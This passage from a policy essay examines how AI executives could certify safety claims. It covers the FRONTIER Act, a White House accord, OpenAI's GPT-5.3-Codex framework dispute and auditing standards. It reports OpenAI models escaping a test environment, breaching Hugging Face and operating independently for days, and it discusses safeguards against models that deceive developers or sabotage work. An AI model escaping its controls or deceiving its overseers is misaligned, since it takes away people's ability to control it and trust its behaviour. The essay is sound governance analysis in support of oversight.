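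The rules for the post-assessment report are stricter. The developer must summarize the IVO's findings for the Under Secretary within 30 days, and it can be penalized for a material misrepresentation or omission regardless of what it knew. The maximum penalty for a violation lasting a year would be $365 million, about 22% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies for IVO assessment, so these fines could hurt far more than California's.

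The bill provides for prison only in its part on emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who willfully violated such an order, or willfully directed someone else to, would face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This could apply to a chief executive, but misleading others about the model before an order was issued would not be a crime under this provision.

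Other law fills part of this gap. A general federal statute makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully lie to a federal agency about something material. It would cover a person who deliberately falsified a post-assessment report, but prosecutors would still have to find out who that person was, whereas an executive certification names in advance someone who had a duty to know.

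### The bill's prospects and the state laws it would displace

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, three of them Democrats. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill's referral to two House committees that day and no later action. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). President Trump opposes federal legislation on the subject.

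If the bill passed, it would displace much of the state law described above. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, gives SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets.

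The federal bill would probably block a state law that made executives certify compliance with a safety framework, because such a law would require a disclosure about how the company manages catastrophic risk. California could also lose its ban on false statements about following a framework, and the federal ban that replaced it would be narrower. Supporters of executive certification therefore have a reason to get it into the federal bill, since passing the bill without it could also prevent states from requiring it.

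### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump that covers internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which some reports list under the name of its AI business, xAI.

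They signed a promise, and if a company breaks it, that alone does not show that anyone lied. An executive certification is different because an investigator can compare it with the facts on the day it was signed.

Much of the accord's wording resembles the language of securities law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes a commitment to "robust internal controls" and describes an independent board-level committee that would review reports on them, a role close to that of an audit committee. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force that oversees the accord and is now director of national intelligence, ran the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020.

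The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

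The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards. An auditor who starts early can tell a company that a proposed standard is too vague to test. But the company will have written the standard itself, and the assurance profession's rules would require the auditor to refuse the engagement if the criteria were unsuitable. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord as reported also doesn't require an officer to certify the controls, so it includes parts of section 404 but not management's own signed assessment.

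Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Its defenders mostly present it as a first step that does not slow the companies down. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was "a start", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The argument from speed has some merit, since the companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months, while the FRONTIER Act would give developers a year after it became law.

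Trump himself gave a weaker defense, telling reporters that these models are so complex that it was very hard for outsiders to get into them. If that is right, it counts against the accord's audits as much as against a regulator's.

Critics have focused on who sets the terms. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks.

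Some auditors are unhappy too, although the accord should bring them business. Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assurance, complains in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules for the profession, partly to protect auditors who do the work properly from cheaper rivals who do not. Established firms would benefit from such rules, so their support should be discounted somewhat. But Enron paid a leading firm for its audits and got lenient ones, and an AI company choosing an auditor now faces even fewer obstacles to shopping around for a lenient one.

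A recent breach suggests what a signed statement might add. The safety push behind the accord came after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Duball, The New York Times found that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier, and that executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Under the accord, an internal team might raise the same concerns and an auditor might find the emails afterwards. If an officer had been required to certify before testing that specified security checks were complete, someone senior would have had to ask about them.

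### What AI executives already certify

Executives at some AI companies already sign certificates that touch on safety, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are public companies, so their chief executives sign the section 302 certificate each quarter. In it, they vouch for the company's disclosure controls, which ought to cover serious AI incidents as well as lawsuits.

Such matters mostly appear in the reports as "risk factors", which are warnings about what could go wrong. In the prospectus for its planned share offering, for example, Anthropic warns that autonomous capabilities "could increase the potential for harm" and that it may face unpredictable legal claims. A warning is hard to prove false, but it can mislead if the event has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet on this theory, because the company had warned in its reports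 of possible privacy problems after it had already found one in its Google+ social network.

An AI executive could face a similar claim for signing a report that warned a model *might* escape its controls, knowing that one already had. But the shareholders would have to show that the escape was material to investors. A flaw that endangered the public but was unlikely to affect the share price might not be material, and the certificate would not cover it.

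## Choosing what to attest: following a process or stating that a model is safe

A certificate meant to protect the public has to cover more than what matters to shareholders. The table lists six statements that an AI executive might sign, ordered from easiest to hardest to support.

| Statement | What would make it false | Who holds the evidence | What it tells the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| We published a safety framework | The document was not public on the date given | Everyone | The company has a written plan |
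| We followed it | The company skipped something the framework required | The company, in its records of tests, approvals and safeguards | The company kept its own rules, strict or loose |
| We disclosed all the evaluations we ran | The report omits a test | The company, and outside testers for their own work | The company did not hide bad results |
| Our tests found no sign of capability X under stated conditions | A test did show signs of X, or the conditions were different | The company, and anyone able to repeat the tests | What these testers could not get the model to do |
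| The model lacks capability X | Anyone gets this model to do X | Nobody has all of it | Whether the model could cause that kind of harm |
| The risk is acceptably low | Nothing definite, unless someone fixes an acceptable level | Nobody has all of it | What most people want to know |

### What each statement commits the signer to

An executive who certifies that a framework exists is unlikely to be wrong, but the public learns little from that certification. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' frameworks. All twelve cover accountability and future updates, but only nine set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Only seven commit to bringing out a model's full abilities in testing.

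An officer's statement that the company followed its safety framework means little if the framework doesn't bind the company to act. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, outlines procedures that the company "may utilize" and steps it "may take" in an emergency, so the company could skip them without breaking the framework. A developer that writes "will" and gives a deadline exposes its officer to far more risk, so certifying compliance alone rewards vague drafting.

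When a rule is precise, company records can show whether staff followed it. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months these filters had not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. An officer who had certified during those months that the filters covered all use of the models would have been wrong, perhaps unknowingly, and system logs could have proved the error.

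A promise to disclose every evaluation keeps a company from publishing only its flattering results, but the promise needs a limit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one hacking benchmark because of technical trouble. The card also shows only a subset of the tests for prohibited content and omits parts of an internal report on safeguards because they could help attackers. These omissions seem reasonable, but an officer who certified that the card disclosed everything would have signed a false statement. A drafter could limit the promise to dangerous-capability evaluations and let the officer send sensitive results to a regulator.

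The same card shows why disclosure has to accompany any statement about a particular test. Irregular, a security company, gave GPT-5.3-Codex simulated multi-stage cyberattacks, and the model solved none of them. An officer could truthfully have certified that this test found no sign that the model could carry out such attacks. But the model had also passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks, so a reader who saw only the Irregular result would have been misled.

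If the officer drops the stated conditions and certifies that the model lacks an ability, they are accountable if anyone later gets the model to show it. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), treats the result of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use.

There is no agreed standard for acceptable risk, as METR also notes, and companies count different things in a model's favor. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic includes the benefits of its own existence as a frontier company when it weighs risks and benefits. Someone who doubts those benefits could accept every test result in the report and still reject the conclusion.

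### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 showed that it can be hard to establish whether a company followed its own framework, although this sounds like the safest of these statements to sign after the bare fact of publication.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, early that month. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a level at which a model could remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. For such models, the Preparedness Framework requires several safeguards, including some against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to protect against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work while they use it.

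The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI probably broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was "confident in our compliance".

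OpenAI based its defense on a note in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. According to the note, OpenAI had meant that these safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability.

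Each side can find some support in the framework. The risk column of the relevant table mentions long-range autonomy, using the words "in conjunction with", but the safeguards column has no such condition. A second table separately requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any High model that has long-range autonomy, so on OpenAI's reading the first requirement adds little. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

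OpenAI could also have accepted that the requirement applied and argued that the model's limits satisfied it, because the framework lists a model's lack of autonomous ability among the claims a company can use to show that it is protected against misalignment. But OpenAI would have had to document that case in a report, and it admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also said its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for such a report, because the monitoring ran after the fact and could not prevent harm.

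The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. The model failed at Irregular's multi-stage attacks, which supports OpenAI's position. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and the Midas Project said that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

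The Midas Project seems to have the better reading of the text, but OpenAI's reading is not absurd. Suppose OpenAI's chief executive had certified on release day that the company had followed its framework. To convict, a prosecutor would have to prove that the executive knew the certification was false. The defense would produce the company's published note explaining its interpretation, along with the judgment of its internal safety experts that the model lacked the relevant autonomy. That would very likely be enough for an acquittal. California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation of the company.

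OpenAI wrote its own rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition, whereas the company in the earlier software subscription example did not write the accounting rule. A certificate could reduce this problem by requiring the officer to attach every interpretation the company relied on, with proof that it adopted each one before the release decision. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before releasing the model.

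The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models had operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were, now that OpenAI's condition about autonomy appeared to have been met.

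Johnston and others also thought that the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, but Johnston acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute. One way for a model to reach Critical is to develop working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this. In August it said that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, as High.

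### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was as capable as the High label implies, but that it could not rule this out.

That phrase follows from how OpenAI tests for a High rating. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding serious flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a benchmark for each. OpenAI considers a model that fails any of the three not High, but one that passes them all only might be High, because the tests are easier than attacking a well-defended network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. In the simulated networks, for example, it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight.

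This suits certification because an officer can sign "we could not rule out capability X, so we applied safeguards Y" without knowing whether the model has X, and an auditor can check whether Y was in place.

A claim that a model lacks a capability needs more scrutiny, because a company that rules a capability out can skip the safeguards. In the same system card, OpenAI wrote that it could rule out High capability in AI self-improvement, which it equates with the work of a strong mid-career research engineer. Such conclusions can rest on a small difference in scores. OpenAI had previously kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High in cybersecurity because the model was not consistent enough. On the benchmark OpenAI uses for consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%.

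OpenAI also treated its uncertainty about the same model in opposite ways. It applied safeguards for hacking because it could not rule out that ability, but it applied none for long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model had that ability. A certificate should require the officer to state which approach the company took for each capability.

The next such decision came quickly. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. By September 1, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI released Astra two days later and described it in *Safety overview* (2026) as the company's first model to reach Critical.

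At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Many other activities stopped until they met new security requirements, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28.

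OpenAI probably has a good case that it followed its framework, because it set stricter requirements and delayed valuable work to meet them. But the company decided for itself when those requirements were good enough to count as a Critical standard, so an officer certifying compliance would again be vouching for the company's own judgment.

Anthropic tends to express its hardest conclusions as degrees of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk of a model's autonomous misbehavior contributing to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Without numbers for these terms, it is hard to say what evidence could show that an officer who had certified the risk as "very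 low" in February was wrong.

The evidence behind such phrases can also be weaker than they suggest. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very low catastrophic risk through automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some unpublished material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer show what the model was unable to do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. SiliconANGLE reported that by August Anthropic still believed AI had not reached its threshold for concern, a doubling of the pace of progress, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

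The survey might have been the best evidence available. An officer could honestly certify what the 16 people answered and how the company chose them, but certifying that the risk was very low would make their opinions sound much firmer than they were.

### Who signs inside the company

Developers already have people who approve these decisions. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 put the final say in various places:

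- **Anthropic:** the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member charged with reducing catastrophic risk.
- **Microsoft:** the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates.
- **Amazon:** senior leadership, which reviews the safeguards before a go/no-go decision.
- **Cohere:** the chief scientist, with authority delegated by the chief executive.
- **Naver:** the board or its risk management committee.

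Microsoft's arrangement comes closest to an executive certification. Its officers must judge whether staff tried in good faith to determine everything the model can do. That is reasonable to ask of executives who cannot repeat the tests themselves, but they may delegate the judgment, which would weaken a legal certificate based on this arrangement.

These approvals mostly give permission to proceed. The person approving weighs risks against benefits, and can make a reasonable decision that turns out to be wrong. A certificate would require the same person to state facts. Whoever had the power to stop the release should sign it, because an officer without that power can do little about bad news except refuse to sign. If the chief executive has delegated the decision, both people could sign. The delegate would attest to what the evidence showed, and the chief executive would attest to having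 given the delegate enough authority and information.

### When the company can rewrite its own rules

All twelve developers in METR's comparison reserve the right to change their frameworks. At OpenAI, changes go through the same internal process as release decisions. Anthropic's board had to approve changes in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

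A company could use this power to keep a certificate true by lowering the standard. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, but it does not stop the developer from weakening the framework.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened important commitments. Until April 2025, OpenAI had committed not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate safeguards. OpenAI also moved the risk of political persuasion from its framework to its terms of service.

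Another clause in the 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. An officer who certified compliance after such a change would partly be certifying facts about another company's safeguards.

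Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to pause training or delay a release if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had dropped this commitment, citing stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) described the rewrite, version 3.0 of the policy, as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

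*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, gives a reasonable defense of the change. GovAI argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. It also welcomes the new Risk Reports, but warns that they still rely largely on self-reporting and that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The argument about honesty has some force for a certificate, because an officer should not have to sign for a pledge that the company privately expects to break.

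Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. One of those revisions, version 3.2 from April 2026, strengthened the policy by giving Anthropic's trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Freezing a framework for a year would make certification easier but would also block improvements like this.

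The phrase "our framework" in a yearly certificate could therefore refer to several documents. A drafter should make the officer name the version that applied to each release decision and list every change that removed or relaxed a requirement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a rough precedent, since it requires officers to report whether their financial controls changed significantly after they evaluated them. An AI certificate could also require the officer to state whether any model released in the months after a change would have failed the earlier version.

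### The case for each kind of certificate

Supporters of process attestation can point out that the signer can know whether it is true. An auditor can inspect the test records, approval memos and filter logs. Anthropic's older policy likewise committed the company to a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, and expressly excluded substantive outcomes from that review. Process attestation also suits a field whose methods are changing quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the similar approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify their claims.

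Someone still has to check whether the company followed its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the California law gives nobody a systematic way to verify compliance. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law produces statements of intent, whereas catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Requiring an officer's signature would help with the first problem by giving the officer a personal reason to check, but it would not fix a weak framework that the company follows perfectly.

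That weakness is the main argument for making executives sign substantive safety claims. If a power plant failed, the company's completed forms would be little comfort to the people nearby. An executive who had to certify that a model could not carry out a major cyberattack would probably demand better tests, fund more outside attempts to break the safeguards, and delay a release if the results were poor. An executive who only had to certify the process could stop asking questions once the checklist was complete.

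But the pressure works only if the executive can find out the answer. When nobody can, a cautious executive will refuse to sign and a confident one will sign anyway, so the requirement may favor companies whose executives doubt themselves least.

A certificate that combines the two seems better than either alone. The officer would certify that the company had complied with a named version of the framework, including any exceptions and interpretations, and had disclosed every dangerous-capability evaluation within a defined scope. For each capability, the officer would state whether the company had found it, ruled it out or been unable to rule it out, and on what evidence. The officer would also certify that they knew of no undisclosed evidence against these findings. Under the law, someone other than the signer would decide how much risk is acceptable.

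Such a certificate has drawbacks. It would be long, and companies would be tempted to advertise the signature and leave out the qualifications. It could also miss risks that nobody had thought to test. And it would need to define carefully which configuration it covers. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test. A certificate that covered only the public version could therefore have been accurate at the time of the breach.

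For GPT-5.3-Codex, a mixed certificate would have required OpenAI's officer to list the missing misalignment safeguards as either an exception or an interpretation, and to state that the company had no robust test for long-range autonomy. OpenAI disclosed most of this in its system card, but the certificate would also have required a named person to read that information and decide whether to sign before OpenAI released the model.

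## Finding a recognized standard to attest against

A certificate that refers to a company's own framework has the same weaknesses as that framework, so a drafter will look for a standard written by someone outside the company. COSO's framework served this purpose for financial controls. No published AI standard passes all four tests for suitable criteria when the claim is about catastrophic risk, but several are good enough for narrower claims, which an officer could sign now.

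### How the candidates score

Suppose an officer wants to certify that the company keeps catastrophic risk from its models under control. The main candidates score roughly like this:

| Candidate | Objective | Measurable | Complete | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Mostly | No | Slightly |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
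| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| EU harmonized standards | Probably | Unknown until final | No | Slightly |
| Developers' own frameworks | No | Varies | Varies | Yes |
| AEF-1 | Mostly | Mostly | No | Partly |

The standards that are easiest to audit tend to reveal least about the model.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organization manages AI, including its policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections. For example, it requires top management to review this management system at planned intervals. Two auditors would almost certainly agree on whether a review happened, because both would ask for the schedule and the minutes, but they might well disagree about whether it was any good. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates,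 including their auditors' competence, and should reduce such disagreements somewhat.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe ISO/IEC 42001 as a check on whether management processes exist. They report that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates that cover model development as well as products. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, so it very likely held one during the eleven months when its bioweapon filters were not running on contractors' platforms. The certifier need not have made a mistake, because a company with a sound procedure for finding failures can still have failures. But it would have been wrong to treat the certificate as evidence about the filters.

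The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a profile for generative AI in 2024. Both are voluntary. Under the framework, a system's remaining risk should stay within the organization's risk tolerance, which NIST deliberately leaves each organization to set. If a company sets its tolerance at "low", two auditors would have as much trouble agreeing on whether a risk is low as on whether it is "acceptable". If the company sets a number, they will probably agree on whether it met that number, but the company will have chosen the number itself. The profile suggests actions for a dozen risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons. An officer who certified "alignment" with the framework and profile would be saying very little that anyone could prove false.

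The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to what a drafter needs. Independent experts wrote it, with several rounds of outside comment, to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most powerful models. An auditor could check compliance with some of the chapter by comparing dates. For example, a developer that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office access to its safety framework within five business days of confirming it.

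Other parts of the code need more judgment. According to Fortune (2026), it requires developers of these models to give external evaluators free access for testing. Suppose a developer gives two university teams a week each. One auditor might call that adequate because the teams finished their tests, while another might call it inadequate because a week is too short to show what the model can do. The code also lets each developer write its own criteria for acceptable risk, though the developer has to justify them. So even under this code, the company defines the most disputed term, but a public authority at least gets to read its criteria.

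Harmonized standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission requested a set for the AI Act in 2023, and the standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. The text could still change, so there is little point in guessing whether auditors would agree about it. The request also concerns "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the standards will mostly not cover frontier models themselves.

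Developers' own frameworks address the right subject, but they can let the company decide when a rule applies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that promises outside testing only "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it and if good testers are available. Two auditors could agree both that no outsider tested the safeguards and that the company broke no rule. The paper gave that framework 25% for its commitment to have third parties repeat evaluations.

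AEF-1 is a voluntary checklist of the conditions under which an outsider tests a model. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organizations, and its current version, the first, dates from December 2025, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). In the wording Bodkin and colleagues quote, the conditions support "a baseline level of independence, access, and transparency". Auditors should mostly agree on whether an evaluator received a particular model or document. However, AEF-1 does not require access to the company's code, development process or staff, and an evaluator could satisfy the whole checklist and still run a weak test.

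Independence may also depend on more than the terms of one evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) asks who defines the harms and metrics, who controls the computing power, and whether evaluators can publish, repeat and continue their work. In one exercise involving Kenya, the public record did not show how long evaluators had access or whether they could renew it. A signer who cites an outside test could reasonably be asked the same questions.

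Some newer schemes combine auditing with technical tests. Desai points to a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It pairs SOC 2, a common examination of a service provider's controls, with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, and repeats the technical tests every quarter. That seems useful for a business buying a customer-service agent, but the public learns little from it about whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

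For now, a certificate could cite different standards for different claims. An officer could certify that an outside evaluation met AEF-1, that the company sent the AI Office the documents the EU code calls for, and that its management system has a current ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If any of these claims were false, an investigator could show it. The drafter should keep each standard next to the claim it supports, because a list of respected standards under the heading "safety" would suggest that they cover far more than they do.

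### What a law can do with a standard

If an officer certifies that a company followed a standard and the company's model later causes serious harm, how much the standard helps the officer depends on how the law uses it.

In the EU, authorities presume that a company following an officially published harmonized standard has met the legal requirements the standard covers. They can rebut this "presumption of conformity", but they have to produce the evidence. The signer can therefore address a narrower factual question, whether the company applied the standard, instead of a broad legal one.

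The AI Act already uses signatures this way for high-risk systems. The provider must draw up a declaration of conformity that states the signer's name and function. This is probably the closest thing to an executive certification in AI law, but the provider is responsible for complying, and the signer need not be a senior executive. This procedure does not cover general-purpose models. Their developers can use the code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard exists, but following the code does not create the presumption of conformity that following a harmonized standard would.

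A safe harbor gives a company a defense if it followed a standard. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. The company has to raise the defense and support it. Because the profile consists mostly of suggestions, both sides can dispute whether a company "substantially complies." A safe harbor also gives companies a reason to choose whichever recognized standard is easiest to satisfy. A legislature that adds a safe harbor to a certification law should therefore be more selective about the standard than Texas was.

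Even where no statute mentions a standard, a court can treat it as evidence of reasonable care. Whether the defendant followed the standard can help or hurt their case, but doesn't settle it. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* decision, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

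The case matters for AI because many of the available standards describe what developers already do. An officer could truthfully certify that the company follows common industry practice, and the company could still lose a negligence case. A recognized standard would probably also help a company show that a statement about catastrophic risk was reasonable, as the good-faith exception in California's SB 53 requires.

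A legislature or agency can also incorporate a standard by reference, which turns the standard's text into law. US nuclear regulations do this with engineering codes for boilers and pressure vessels. To prove that a certificate was false, a prosecutor can then compare the facts with a written rule. That makes incorporation the best basis for a certificate backed by criminal penalties, provided the standard is precise enough.

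Incorporation has drawbacks, though. Federal agencies can incorporate only a specific edition, so a revision has no legal effect until an agency adopts it. A statute that automatically adopted every later revision would let a private body change the law, and perhaps the definition of a criminal offence, without any public official approving the change. ISO also charges for its standards, but employees, journalists and others who might notice a false certificate should be able to read the standard the officer certified against.

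The SEC avoided most of this under section 404 by requiring a "suitable, recognized" framework instead of a particular one. If an AI law copied that wording today, officers would have no framework that clearly qualified for the broad claim. A regulator could start smaller by recognizing specific editions of standards for specific claims, such as AEF-1 for the conditions of outside tests.

### Laws that point to standards nobody has written

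Legislators have often written as if the standards already existed. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require compliance audits, refers to generally accepted auditing approaches. The phrase resembles the "generally accepted auditing standards" of accounting, which the profession wrote, revised and taught to its members over decades. Nobody has yet developed equivalent standards for frontier AI. Two auditors could use quite different approaches under the bill and each find colleagues who accept theirs.

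SB 53 has a milder version of the problem. It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A company can meet that requirement with a short description of its approach, even if the standards contain little.

Banking might seem a better place to look, because American banks have spent years managing the risk that a mathematical model gives them wrong answers. Regulators revised their guidance on the subject in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* explains what banks should do:

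- test a model's design and assumptions before using it;
- compare its outputs with what later happened;
- keep an inventory of models and adequate documentation;
- have independent experts with enough standing in the bank to force changes challenge the model, which regulators call "effective challenge".

Much of this would make sense at an AI company, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC, the federal regulator of national banks, repeated the exclusion when it announced the revision.

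Banks must still meet regulators' general expectations for risk management when they use these systems, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, and the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. Even if the guidance covered generative AI, it would be a poor basis for a certificate because it sets no "enforceable standards", and the Federal Reserve states that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it.

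The exclusion is still a warning for anyone drafting an AI certificate. Banking regulators have more experience supervising models than almost any other officials, and they chose not to extend their principles to this technology for now. Part of the difficulty may be the lack of outcomes to check predictions against. A bank can compare predicted loan losses with actual ones every quarter, but nobody can collect a similar record of AI catastrophes.

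### The plans for an industry standards body

The leading AI companies want a large role in writing the missing standards. They raised the idea with the leaders of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, in the first half of 2026. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argued that governments should accept the offer but add government and civil society to the process and make the resulting standards enforceable.

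Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a more detailed plan in July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed an American standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that polices brokerage firms under the SEC's oversight. The new body would work in stages:

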